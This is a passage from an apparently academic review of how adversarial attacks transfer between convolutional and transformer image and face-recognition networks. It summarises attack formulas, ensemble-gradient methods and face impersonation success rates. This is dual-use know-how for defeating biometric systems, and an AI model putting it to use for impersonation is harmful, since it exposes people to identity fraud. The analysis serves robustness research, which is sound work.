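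The table gives average success rates in per cent on three convolutional victims (DenseNet-201, BiT and ConvNeXt) and five transformers, including three ViTs and Swin.

| Surrogate | Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (transformer) | Ordinary iterative | 25.8 | 49.3 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | Momentum | 51.1 | 68.0 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | MIG | 81.2 | 89.9 |
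| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | Ordinary iterative | 22.5 | 12.3 |
| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | Momentum | 48.9 | 26.9 |
| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | MIG | 87.1 | 63.0 |

With DeiT-B as the surrogate, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower on convolutional networks than on transformers under the ordinary attack, and 9 points lower under MIG. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, the rate was lower on transformers, by 10 points under the ordinary attack and 24 under MIG. The success rate on the other family, as a share of the rate on the surrogate's own family, rose under MIG for both surrogates. For Inception-v4 it rose from 54 to 72 per cent, so the gap from convolutional networks to transformers widened in percentage points but narrowed as a ratio.

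Under the two older attacks, adversarial images made with DeiT-B fooled the convolutional victims slightly more often than those made with any of Ma and colleagues' three convolutional surrogates, VGG19, MNAS and Inception-v4. Choosing a surrogate from the same family therefore gave no advantage against convolutional victims, and the surrogate's family made a large difference only when the victim was a transformer. This differs from Mahmood and colleagues' results for ResNets, where the surrogate and the victim were versions of the same design. Ma and colleagues' convolutional surrogates had less in common with their victims.

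ConvNeXt was also harder to fool than the averages show. MIG perturbations from Inception-v4 succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time on DenseNet-201 but 75.2 per cent on ConvNeXt, close to the 73.0 per cent on ViT-S. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, ConvNeXt was the most resistant of the eight victims. ConvNeXt shares much of its design with transformers, so including it can change the measured gap between the two families.

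Ma and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images that a victim model misclassified before the attack. Including such images may have raised all these rates slightly, but they were probably rare, because all six surrogates had to classify an image correctly for it to be chosen.

### Mixing the families in defence and attack

If few perturbations fool both families, a system that uses both should be harder to attack. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a ViT-L and a large BiT network, picking one of the two at random to classify each image. Its expected failure rate is the average of the two networks' failure rates. On ImageNet, an attack that always fooled ViT-L transferred to BiT 26.3 per cent of the time, so it would fool the pair

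(100 + 26.3) / 2 ≈ 63 per cent

of the time. That seems to save 37 per cent of the images, but only if the attacker ignores one of the networks.

An attacker with access to both can follow a weighted sum of their gradients:

g = α₁ ∇L(BiT) + α₂ φ ⊙ ∇L(ViT)

The weights α₁ and α₂ balance the two networks. The map φ multiplies the image by an estimate of how much attention each region receives across all the layers, so the attack focuses more on regions that influence the ViT. This self-attention gradient attack fooled the pair 74.0 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 91.8 per cent on ImageNet. A small perturbation can therefore fool both networks even when attacks transfer poorly between them.

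The defence worked better against attackers without access to the networks. One attack searched for a perturbation by submitting up to 10,000 queries per image. The pair's robust accuracy against this attack was 66.5 percentage points higher than a single network's on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from the random choice of network, because the same image can receive different answers on different queries, which disrupts the search even if both networks would eventually fail. The other attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training data, labelled it by querying the defence and trained a surrogate on the answers. The pair classified 57 per cent of the altered images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single network.

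That surrogate was a single ViT, but an attacker who expects a mixed defence can use one surrogate from each family. Ma and colleagues combined the integrated gradients of VGG19 and DeiT-S to produce perturbations that fooled other convolutional networks 90.0 per cent of the time and other transformers 92.5 per cent. Against the same networks, perturbations computed on VGG19 alone achieved 85.1 and 51.3 per cent, and those computed on DeiT-S alone achieved 77.7 and 93.2 per cent. Computing a perturbation on each surrogate separately and then blending the two worked less well than combining the gradients, at 73.8 and 87.6 per cent, because neither perturbation could be adjusted to the other during the attack.

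Ma and colleagues did not attack a mixed defence, but choosing randomly between convolutional and transformer networks would give little protection against images that fool nine in ten networks of either kind. The defence depends on the attacker using surrogates from only one family.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have improved transfer without removing the difference between the families. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, changed what the attack maximises on the surrogate:

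loss = CE(q, y) + γ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the surrogate's class probabilities for the original image, q contains those for the altered image, and y is the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by γ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Ordinary distillation trains one network to match another's outputs, whereas this attack pushes the surrogate's output away from its output for the original image.

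The new term has no effect on the first step if the attack starts from the original image, because p and q are then equal and the divergence is at its minimum. It also adds little information when the surrogate is almost certain about the original image. If p gives the correct class a probability of 1, the divergence reduces to −log q for that class, which is the cross-entropy again, so any benefit must come from the probability the surrogate gives to other classes. Wu and colleagues report better transfer to convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. The method needs only the surrogate's outputs and gradients, so it can use surrogates from either family.

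A-SAGE, by contrast, is built around attention. Zheng, Li and Liu presented it in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye* at AAAI 2026 as a way to falsify a transformer's explanation along with its answer. One part of the loss spreads the attention weights more evenly. Another lowers the relevance of important patches and raises that of the background in a relevance map, which estimates how much each patch contributed to the answer.

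A-SAGE fooled ViT-B 79.4 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 49.7 per cent of the time with the transformer CaiT-S as the surrogate, but CaiT-S was the best of four surrogates. With ViT-B as the surrogate, A-SAGE fooled ResNet-50 only 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.0 per cent for the older momentum attack. The table shows the results on two convolutional victims, averaged over all four surrogates, in per cent. FDAP is an earlier attack on transformers that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison.

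| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 37.1 | 22.3 |
| FDAP | 42.5 | 36.9 |
| A-SAGE | 35.6 | 29.3 |

A-SAGE mainly improves transfer between transformers. With CaiT-S as the surrogate, the momentum attack had an average success rate of 35 per cent on seven other transformers and 27 per cent on the two ResNets. A-SAGE raised these rates to 87 and 45 per cent, so the gap between transformers and ResNets grew from 8 points to 41.

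Some of this growth may come from weak comparison results. In Zheng and colleagues' tables, the momentum attack from CaiT-S fools ViT-B only 14.8 per cent of the time. Wei and colleagues had reported an average of 41.2 per cent on ViT-B from three transformer surrogates, including a CaiT-S, at the same budget. Two other entries for attacks on ViT-B repeat the rate on the surrogate itself, which suggests a copying mistake. Without ViT-B, the increase is still large, from 11 points to 43.

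Zheng and colleagues also tested ResMLP and Mixer, two networks that divide the image into patches but have no attention. A-SAGE perturbations made on CaiT-S fooled ResMLP 82.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as they fooled the transformers, and Mixer 57.7 per cent of the time. Both rates are higher than the rate for ResNet-50. A network without attention can therefore be vulnerable to perturbations from a transformer, even when the attack was designed to disrupt attention. The shared division into patches may contribute, or similarities in training may.

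MIG reduced the drop in success when attacks move from a transformer surrogate to a convolutional victim, while A-SAGE increased it, so the gap between the two kinds of network is not closing steadily as attacks improve. For attacks from a convolutional network to a transformer, Ma and colleagues report the highest average success rates from a single surrogate in these studies, at 51 to 63 per cent. A-SAGE has no results in that direction because its loss function requires a surrogate with attention.

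### How the victims change a ranking

Many transfer attacks were developed and tested only on convolutional networks. To see whether their reported advantages hold more widely, Yu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on 18 victim models. These were four ordinary convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks (whose units communicate in discrete pulses) and three dynamic networks (which examine selected parts of an image in several stages).

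Two of the attacks modify how gradients pass backwards through a ResNet. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the connections that bypass the network's layers, and linear backpropagation ignores some of the activation functions. The table gives their success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
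| Ordinary iterative | 49.0 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Linear backpropagation | 92.9 | 55.6 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Skip gradient method | 84.6 | 42.5 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Linear backpropagation outperforms the skip gradient method on both convolutional victims but does worse on all three transformers. Testing only on convolutional victims would therefore have favoured the weaker attack against transformers. The ranking of other pairs of methods also reverses. Blurring the gradient, which is meant to make a perturbation less sensitive to small shifts, lowered the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but slightly raised it for attacks from ResNet-50 to ViT-B. Between two ViTs, it lowered the rate from 57.6 to 39.8 per cent.

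Transformers also differ from one another as victims. An ordinary iterative attack generated on ViT-B fooled the convolutional VGG16 17.0 per cent of the time, but Swin-B, another transformer, only 14.0 per cent. Self-ensemble, an attack that uses the predictions of a ViT's intermediate layers, raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 10.2 to 14.9 per cent but lowered it on Swin-B from 14.0 to 9.6 per cent. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' own statement that Self-ensemble improves transfer to every victim. Results from plain ViTs are therefore an unreliable guide to the Swin networks in Dutta and Zhang's face experiment.

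To reduce the influence of any single victim network, Yu and colleagues proposed three summary scores: the success rate against the averaged output of all 18 networks, the number of networks an image fools, and the share of images that fool all 18. These scores can still rank attacks differently. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, linear backpropagation fooled the most networks on average, 8.3 compared with 7.7 for the skip gradient method. But the skip gradient method had a higher success rate against the averaged output, 21.6 per cent compared with 13.4, and fooled all 18 networks more often.

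Random resizing and padding on ViT-B, a transformer surrogate, did best on the strictest score, producing images that fooled all 18 networks 5.6 per cent of the time. No attack from ResNet-50 exceeded 1.3 per cent. These scores depend on which networks are attacked. The benchmark includes seven spiking or dynamic networks and only four ordinary convolutional ones, so it does not give convolutional networks and transformers equal weight.

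### Targeted transfer

Yu and colleagues also repeated their tests with targeted attacks, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each image. White-box success was about as high as in the untargeted tests, but transfer fell to nearly zero for most victims and attacks. Among the transformer surrogates, the best results came from ViT-B and DeiT-B with random resizing. PNA, MIG and A-SAGE were all evaluated with untargeted attacks, so their high transfer rates do not show that they could make a victim predict a particular class.

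A large drop is expected because only one of the 999 wrong classes now counts as success. If a perturbation caused errors in half of the images and those errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, a particular class would come up in only 0.05 per cent of images. Real errors tend to fall in classes similar to the correct one, but a randomly chosen target is seldom one of them. A targeted perturbation transfers only if it moves the image towards the same class in both networks.

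Near-zero success rates also make it impossible to compare the families. If targeted attacks fail on most victims, including many that resemble the surrogate, the results cannot show how much harder it is to transfer an attack from a convolutional network to a transformer. White-box attacks have the opposite problem when they succeed almost every time.

The tests may also have underestimated how well targeted attacks can transfer. The main experiments ran the attack for 40 steps, and a perturbation may need many more to transfer. The usual cross-entropy loss also can barely fall further once the surrogate assigns the target class a high probability, even if the victim model still assigns it a low one. Methods designed for targeted transfer could therefore achieve higher success rates.

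Impersonation can transfer much more often under other conditions, as it did between Swin-S and a convolutional network in Jung and colleagues' face reconstruction experiment, which set no limit on pixel changes. The near-zero transfer rate for image classifiers, measured with a random target class and a limit of 16 levels per pixel, therefore cannot be used to predict how often impersonation will transfer between face networks.

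## Explanations of why transfer depends on architecture

Attacks usually transfer less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either family, but the gap varies so much between studies that researchers cannot identify its cause from transfer rates alone. They have proposed overlapping explanations based on the networks' gradients, the patterns they learn, the level of detail they rely on, the parts of the face they use, and how they arrange faces in the embedding space. Most of the direct tests used ordinary images and untargeted attacks, and only the work on embedding spaces used faces.

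### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple approximation of how much effect an attack loses in transfer. Let ℓ be the victim's loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and g its gradient at the image x. For a small perturbation r,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + r · g

The attacker cannot compute g and uses the surrogate's gradient ĝ instead. With a budget of ε in the ℓ2 norm, the perturbation that raises the surrogate's loss most is r = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. Substituting this into the first formula gives

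change in the victim's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are the same, the cosine is 1 and the change is ε‖g‖. A transferred attack keeps only a fraction of that effect, equal to the cosine. For impersonation the attacker lowers the distance to the target instead of raising a loss, which changes the signs but not the result.

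The median white-box impersonation of ArcFace in RobFR needed a perturbation of 0.66 pixel levels. If a surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with ArcFace's, the transferred attack would need 0.66 / 0.1 = 6.6 levels for the same effect. With a cosine of 0.5, it would need about 1.3. Poor alignment can turn an invisible change into one well above the 2 levels at which Li, Khalil and colleagues found noise easy to see.

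A cosine of 0.1 is still far higher than chance would produce. A 112 by 112 pixel colour face crop has 37,632 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√37,632, or 0.005.

Many attacks change every pixel by the same amount and use only the sign of the gradient. For these, the counterpart of the cosine is

Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) gᵢ / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

This measure is the share of the victim's total gradient strength for which the two networks' gradients point in the same direction, minus the share for which they point in opposite directions. A value of 0.1 means that the directions match for 55 per cent of the total and are opposite for 45 per cent.

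Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten eights and nines, using several simple classifiers and small neural networks. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and the transferred attack came closer to the white-box result. Each image had only one possible wrong answer, so the test could not distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. The test included no transformers, and the study used faces only in separate experiments on attacks that tamper with the training data.

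### What alignment leaves unexplained

The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so gradient alignment alone cannot explain why perturbations from ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 almost twice as often as the reverse. Under the linear approximation, the difference must come from how large a perturbation is needed to fool each model in a white-box attack. This fits measurements by Shao and colleagues, in which ViT-B still classified 48.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly under an untargeted attack of about a quarter of a pixel level, compared with 28.2 per cent for a variant of ResNet-50.

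Transfer can also be asymmetric between convolutional networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that perturbations from VGG16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round. An asymmetry between a ViT and a ResNet therefore does not by itself show that attention is responsible.

Demontis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the stability of the surrogate. If its loss changes a lot when it is trained on a different sample of the same data, an attack may exploit a feature of that one training run. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates had steadier losses, and attacks made on them transferred better. This is consistent with the success of methods such as MIG, which averages gradients along a path, against both convolutional and transformer classifiers.

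The linear approximation holds only while the gradient stays roughly constant. In the example above, the transferred perturbation is ten times as large as the white-box one, and the victim's gradient could change direction considerably over that distance. The figure of 6.6 levels is therefore illustrative, and the true requirement could be higher or lower. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that small-scale roughness in the loss surface, which a single gradient cannot capture, harms transfer. Iterative attacks also recompute the surrogate's gradient at every step, so its alignment with the victim's gradient matters along the whole path.

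A linear approximation may be especially poor for transformers. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) moved images in a straight line through pixel space towards their adversarial versions and tracked the features of ViT-B and Swin-B. At some points the features changed direction sharply.

The formula is nevertheless useful for comparing the other explanations. If we divide an image into separate parts, such as regions of the face or bands of fine and coarse detail, the cosine becomes

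cos φ = Σₖ âₖ aₖ cos φₖ

Here âₖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient within part k divided by the gradient's total length, aₖ is the same ratio for the victim, and φₖ is the angle between the two networks' gradients within that part. Two networks can therefore be misaligned because they are sensitive to different parts of the image, or because they respond differently to the same part.

### Shared non-robust features

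*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data called non-robust features. These patterns predict the correct class well, but small changes to the input can reverse them and people cannot make sense of them. In a task with two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is predictive if its value usually has the same sign as the label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can flip the sign of its value.

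If a pattern belongs to the data rather than to one network, several networks can learn it, so a perturbation that alters it can transfer between them. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns can account for much of the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10 and on a small version of ImageNet.

On this view, architecture affects transfer because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. The high transfer rates between similar convolutional face networks are consistent with this explanation. But the training loss must also affect which features a network uses, because impersonation attacks often failed to transfer from CosFace-IR to SphereFace-IR, which has the same backbone.

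*FACESEC* found that knowing the training data helped dodging attacks far less than knowing the architecture did. This is harder to explain if the features come from the data, because an attacker who knows the data should then gain a lot. However, if the surrogates shared pre-trained weights with their victims, those weights would have given them many of the same features.

The main weakness of explaining transfer by shared features is that the explanation can fit almost any transfer rate, since high transfer is taken as evidence that two networks share features and low transfer as evidence that they do not. To predict transfer, researchers would need to measure the shared features separately from the attack.

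*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and reports that using this link produced highly effective targeted attacks that transferred between classifiers. If the same is true of faces, a faint perturbation could work by reproducing real facial traits too weakly for people to notice. Such a perturbation would be more likely to transfer than a pattern unrelated to the target's appearance.

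### High and low frequencies

An image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as shading across a cheek, and the high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Shao and colleagues attribute the robustness of ViTs to a weaker reliance on high frequencies. To test this, they computed an untargeted perturbation r for each network, then kept only some of its frequencies:

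x′ = x + IDCT( DCT(r) ⊙ m )

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) converts pixels into frequencies, the mask m removes unwanted frequencies, and IDCT converts the rest back into pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, with a budget of about 2.5 pixel levels before filtering.

| Network | Unaltered images | Low frequencies kept | High frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
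| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| Mixer | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ViT-B with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation alone defeated every network in the table except the plain ViT. Attention does not guarantee this resistance, since ViT-B lost most of it when given ResNet features instead of raw patches. Cutting the image into patches does not guarantee it either, because Mixer also does that and was still defeated. The low-frequency part harmed ViT-B and the ResNet-50 variant about equally.

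The two filtered columns are not directly comparable because the low-frequency filter kept about 2 per cent of the components and the high-frequency filter kept about 73 per cent. Shao and colleagues also filtered the perturbations only after computing them, so an attack designed to use low frequencies might be more effective.

The results for plain ViTs do not carry over to Swin. Under AutoAttack, with perturbations of about a quarter of one pixel intensity level, Swin-S was 7.9 per cent accurate, compared with 39.8 per cent for ViT-B and 13.2 per cent for the ResNet-50 variant.

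Shao and colleagues use the frequency result to explain why perturbations transferred better from ViTs to convolutional networks than the reverse. They suggest that high-frequency patterns tend to be specific to one network, so an attack on a ViT has to rely more on patterns that other networks share. This explanation fits the results on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, where attacks transferred better from ResNets to plain ViTs than the reverse. Shao and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by transferring the filtered perturbations to other networks.

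A difference in frequency also has to be extreme to reduce transfer greatly on its own. Suppose that 90 per cent of a ResNet's squared gradient length lies in the high frequencies and 90 per cent of a ViT's lies in the low ones. If the networks agreed perfectly within each band, their cosine would be

√0.9 · √0.1 + √0.1 · √0.9 = 0.6

A transferred attack would then need about 1.7 times the white-box perturbation. The cosine would fall to 0.1 this way only if each network had 99.75 per cent of its squared gradient length in its preferred band. A large loss of transfer therefore probably also occurs because the networks respond differently to the same frequencies.

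### Changes of phase

Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. Shifting the phases moves edges and shapes without changing how much of each frequency the image contains. Kim, Kim and Lee built untargeted attacks that changed the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels directly, and compared them at equal image quality rather than equal pixel budgets.

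When success rates were high, the pixel attack was strongest against two ResNets, and the phase attack was strongest against two ViTs and Swin-B. The phase attack put most of its distortion into high frequencies on ResNet-50 and into low frequencies on the transformers. Restricting the phase attack to high frequencies made it stronger against ResNet-50 and much weaker against ViT-B.

In another experiment, Kim, Kim and Lee combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9 per cent of the resulting images to the class of the photograph that supplied the phases, while ResNet-50 assigned 2.0 per cent. Each network assigned less than 0.3 per cent to the class of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. The transformer therefore recovered much more information from phase alone.

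Training can change how vulnerable a transformer is to phase changes. DeiT-S was less vulnerable, and behaved more like a ResNet, when it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. Most of the transformers had also been trained on more data than the ResNets, but the general pattern remained when the comparison was limited to networks trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset.

Transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks to phase changes only when the typical change was above roughly 0.8 to 1.4 pixel levels. White-box impersonation in RobFR needed smaller changes than that on every ordinary network, so sensitivity to phase may make little difference there. It is more likely to matter for transferred attacks, which often allow changes of 8 levels or more, but Kim, Kim and Lee did not test transfer.

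### Frequency and visibility

If an attack has to change low frequencies to fool a transformer, fine noise alone will not be enough. The attack may have to alter shading or the position of features over a larger area. Whether people would notice depends on the change. They might miss a slight brightening of the whole face, while a blotch on smooth skin could stand out more than fine noise of the same size.

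Kim, Kim and Lee obtained similar rankings with four image-quality measures, including LPIPS and a version of SSIM, so their result does not depend on one score. They did not ask people to judge the images. The closest evidence on faces is Dutta and Zhang's patch experiment, where patches for Swin networks were more visible than those for convolutional networks, although on ImageNet they were less visible. A fixed preference for low frequencies cannot explain that reversal unless the images or the training also differed in some other way.

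General reviews now include the frequency account, sometimes with errors. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) attributes a robust accuracy of 59.8 per cent in Shao and colleagues' study to adversarial training that took frequency into account. The figure belongs to a ViT trained without adversarial images, using sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

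### Attention to different parts of the face

The decomposition of the cosine also applies to Yang and colleagues' suggestion that face networks rely on different facial regions. If one network had 90 per cent of its squared gradient length around the eyes and another had 90 per cent around the mouth, the cosine could still reach 0.6. A much lower value would require almost no overlap between the regions, or gradients that point in different directions within the same region. The measured overlap also depends on how finely one divides the face, because two networks may both use the eyes but rely on different pixels there.

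Li and Shao's attention-aggregated attack, which spreads the attack over more facial features, raised average impersonation success between four convolutional networks by less than 5 percentage points. This suggests that the facial regions a network uses affect transfer, but not that they explain most failures. If a convolutional network and a transformer differ more in the regions they use than two convolutional networks do, the method should help more between the two families. Li and Shao did not test this because their experiments included no transformer.

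Kim, Kim and Lee measured how attacks on ordinary photographs changed the attention of DeiT-S. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. At a typical change of about 0.8 pixel levels, the attention maps before and after the attack had an average correlation of 0.87 for magnitude attacks, 0.89 for phase attacks and 0.92 for pixel attacks.

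They conclude that phase attacks disturb attention most and that this helps explain why phase attacks are strong. But in their results, magnitude attacks disturbed attention slightly more, even though they were usually weaker. All three correlations are high, so the attacks left most of the attention pattern in place.

Attention maps are an indirect measure of what a network uses. Mondal and Jagtap note that rollout ignores some of the operations in a ViT and does not distinguish between classes. They also describe experiments on language models in which very different attention weights led to almost the same prediction. A more direct test would confine perturbations to one facial region at a time and measure their transfer in both directions.

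### The same arrangement of faces in different networks

Two face networks can give the same photograph completely different embeddings and still agree on which faces are similar. An isometry is a mapping that preserves distances. Two networks f and h are nearly isometric if, for any two faces u and v,

f(u) · f(v) ≈ h(u) · h(v)

If the two sides were exactly equal for every pair, the two networks would arrange the faces in the same shape. A single rotation, possibly with a reflection, would then turn one set of embeddings into the other.

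To find the best rotation W, researchers embed the same photographs with both networks, write the results as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and solve

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The solution is W = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. A rotation cannot stretch or bend the space, so it can align two networks well only if their embeddings already have nearly the same shape.

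*Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a linear map could align the embeddings of ten convolutional networks that differed in design, training data and loss. At a false accept rate of 1 per cent, the networks recognised matching faces 96 per cent of the time on average when both embeddings came from the same network. When they came from two different networks, the rate was 91 per cent after a rotation and 95 per cent after a general linear map, which can also stretch the space.

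Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to a transformer, KPRPE, which is a ViT that also uses facial landmarks. The ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace networks in the test have ResNet backbones. They fitted the rotations on 70 per cent of the people and tested them on the rest. In the table, "identification" is the percentage of times the closest match was the right person, and "verification" is the percentage of matching pairs the networks accepted at a false accept rate of 1 per cent. CFP is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the test used only the frontal ones.

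| Rotation | Backbones | CFP identification | CFP verification | LFW identification | LFW verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | ResNet to ResNet | 98.5 | 68.4 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | ResNet to ViT | 78.0 | 69.3 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| KPRPE to MagFace | ViT to ResNet | 76.7 | 58.0 | 98.8 | 96.6 |

Without a rotation, identification succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. With a rotation, the success rate on CFP was about 20 points lower between a convolutional network and a transformer than between the two ResNets. This gap almost disappeared on LFW. In verification, the task most relevant to impersonation, the rotation from AdaFace to the ViT worked slightly better than the one between the two ResNets. These results give little reason to think that convolutional and transformer networks arrange faces very differently, although they include only one transformer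 trained for faces.

Rubab and colleagues also compared general-purpose models that had not been trained to recognise faces. CLIP, here a ViT, and ALIGN, which is convolutional, were both trained to match images with text, and a rotation from CLIP to ALIGN gave 94.6 per cent identification on CFP. A rotation between DINOv2 and another ViT, trained with different objectives, gave 81.6 per cent. A network's training objective can therefore affect the shape of its embedding space more than whether it uses convolution or attention.

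### From similar embeddings to transferable attacks

If one network's embeddings were an exact rotation of another's on every possible image, an altered photograph would be equally far from the target in both embedding spaces, and the gradients of that distance would be identical. Every impersonation attack would then transfer perfectly between the two networks. Pixel attacks do not transfer perfectly, so the near-isometry must break down on altered images.

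This is not a contradiction, because the studies fitted and tested their rotations on natural photographs. A change to a photograph can have a part t that leads towards another natural face and a remainder n that looks like noise. For small changes, with J for the derivative of the victim's embedding,

h(x + t + n) ≈ h(x) + Jt + Jn

Near-isometry implies that the victim's response to t is roughly a rotated version of the surrogate's, but it doesn't limit the response to n in this way. Changes to features that distinguish real people should therefore transfer between architectures better than pixel noise does. The high transfer between Swin-S and a ResNet in Jung and colleagues' face reconstruction experiment fits this prediction.

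Kim and colleagues tested a related idea in their study of generated faces. They embedded the same set of images with two networks and blended each network's embeddings using the same random weights. They generated a face from each blend and used a third network to check whether the two faces matched. Over 10,000 blends, nearly all the pairs matched when the images were faces chosen to represent a shared attribute, such as sex. A smaller but noticeable share matched when the faces were chosen at random, and hardly any matched when the images were random pixels.

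This supports the prediction that faces transfer between networks better than noise does. But an image made only of random pixels is very different from a face with a faint perturbation, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial attacks. The test also compared kinds of image rather than families of network.

The attack in the same study assumes that faces with a shared attribute span k of the d directions in the embedding space. To support this, Kim and colleagues identified the main directions in which such faces vary and found that blends of these directions still produced faces with the attribute.

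The average similarity between a random target and its closest point in that set is √(k/d), which follows from symmetry. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the k directions together average k/d. The squared cosine has a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. For k = 100 and d = 512, its average is 0.195 and its standard deviation is about 0.025, so most cosines fall between 0.38 and 0.49.

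In their later study of strict thresholds, Kim and colleagues measured how much similarity the attack loses when the surrogate and the victim arrange faces differently. The average similarity between the generated face and the target was 0.46 with full access to the network and 0.33 with a ResNet surrogate against a ViT. With full access, a generator that introduced no error would have raised the similarity to 0.53, and choosing better directions would have raised it further to 0.64. The mismatch between the networks therefore accounted for a substantial part of the lost similarity but not all of it, and it included the effects of different training data and loss functions as well as architecture.

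### A test with reconstructed faces

If natural-looking changes transfer easily between architectures, faces reconstructed from a stored embedding should work on many networks. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. Its method predicts descriptions of facial features, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, from the embedding, then uses both the descriptions and the embedding to generate a face. The table shows success rates on LFW, in per cent, at a false accept rate of 0.1 per cent. "Older" is the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison.

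| Network tested | ArcFace embedding: older | ArcFace embedding: CLIP-FTI | ElasticFace embedding: older | ElasticFace embedding: CLIP-FTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.1 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| ElasticFace | 83.9 | 91.6 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| HRNet | 51.6 | 65.2 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| AttentionNet | 34.0 | 43.6 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| GhostNet | 18.7 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 38.9 |

An adversarial face can look natural and still fail on another convolutional network. With an ArcFace embedding, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4 per cent on ArcFace to 27.6 per cent on GhostNet. None of the five networks is a transformer. AttentionNet, despite its name, is a convolutional network with added attention modules. All five were trained on the same face dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, so different training data is unlikely to explain the large drop.

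If different architectures share a reliance on facial features, the added descriptions of those features should help most on unfamiliar networks. The results support this prediction with ArcFace embeddings, where the descriptions raised attack success by 9 to 14 points on HRNet, AttentionNet and GhostNet, but not with ElasticFace embeddings, where the gain was about half a point or less.

Dai and colleagues' results also do not show that reconstructed faces transfer better than pixel noise. In Li and Shao's two groups of convolutional networks with mostly different backbones, ordinary pixel attacks had average success rates of 48 and 77 per cent. The two studies used different thresholds and photographs, so their rates cannot be used to rank the two kinds of attack, but reconstructed faces have no obvious advantage. Dai and colleagues also compared each reconstruction with the photograph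 that had produced the embedding, which is easier to match than a new photograph of the person.

The reconstructions may have failed because an embedding does not contain everything that another network uses to recognise a face. Near-isometry describes the overall arrangement of many faces, and small errors can still push an individual face below a threshold. The AgeDB results would be a useful check, but the study reports two figures for the same attack on ArcFace, 90.0 and 94.1 per cent.

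### Why targeted attacks need more agreement

Targeted attacks were known to be hard to transfer before vision transformers existed. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that untargeted attacks on ImageNet transferred much better than targeted ones, and that using several surrogate models together helped targeted attacks transfer. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large study in which targeted attacks did not transfer between architectures.

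One reason is that two classifiers may both rely on the same non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, but associate it with different classes. A perturbation that adds the texture would then fool both, but they would give different wrong answers.

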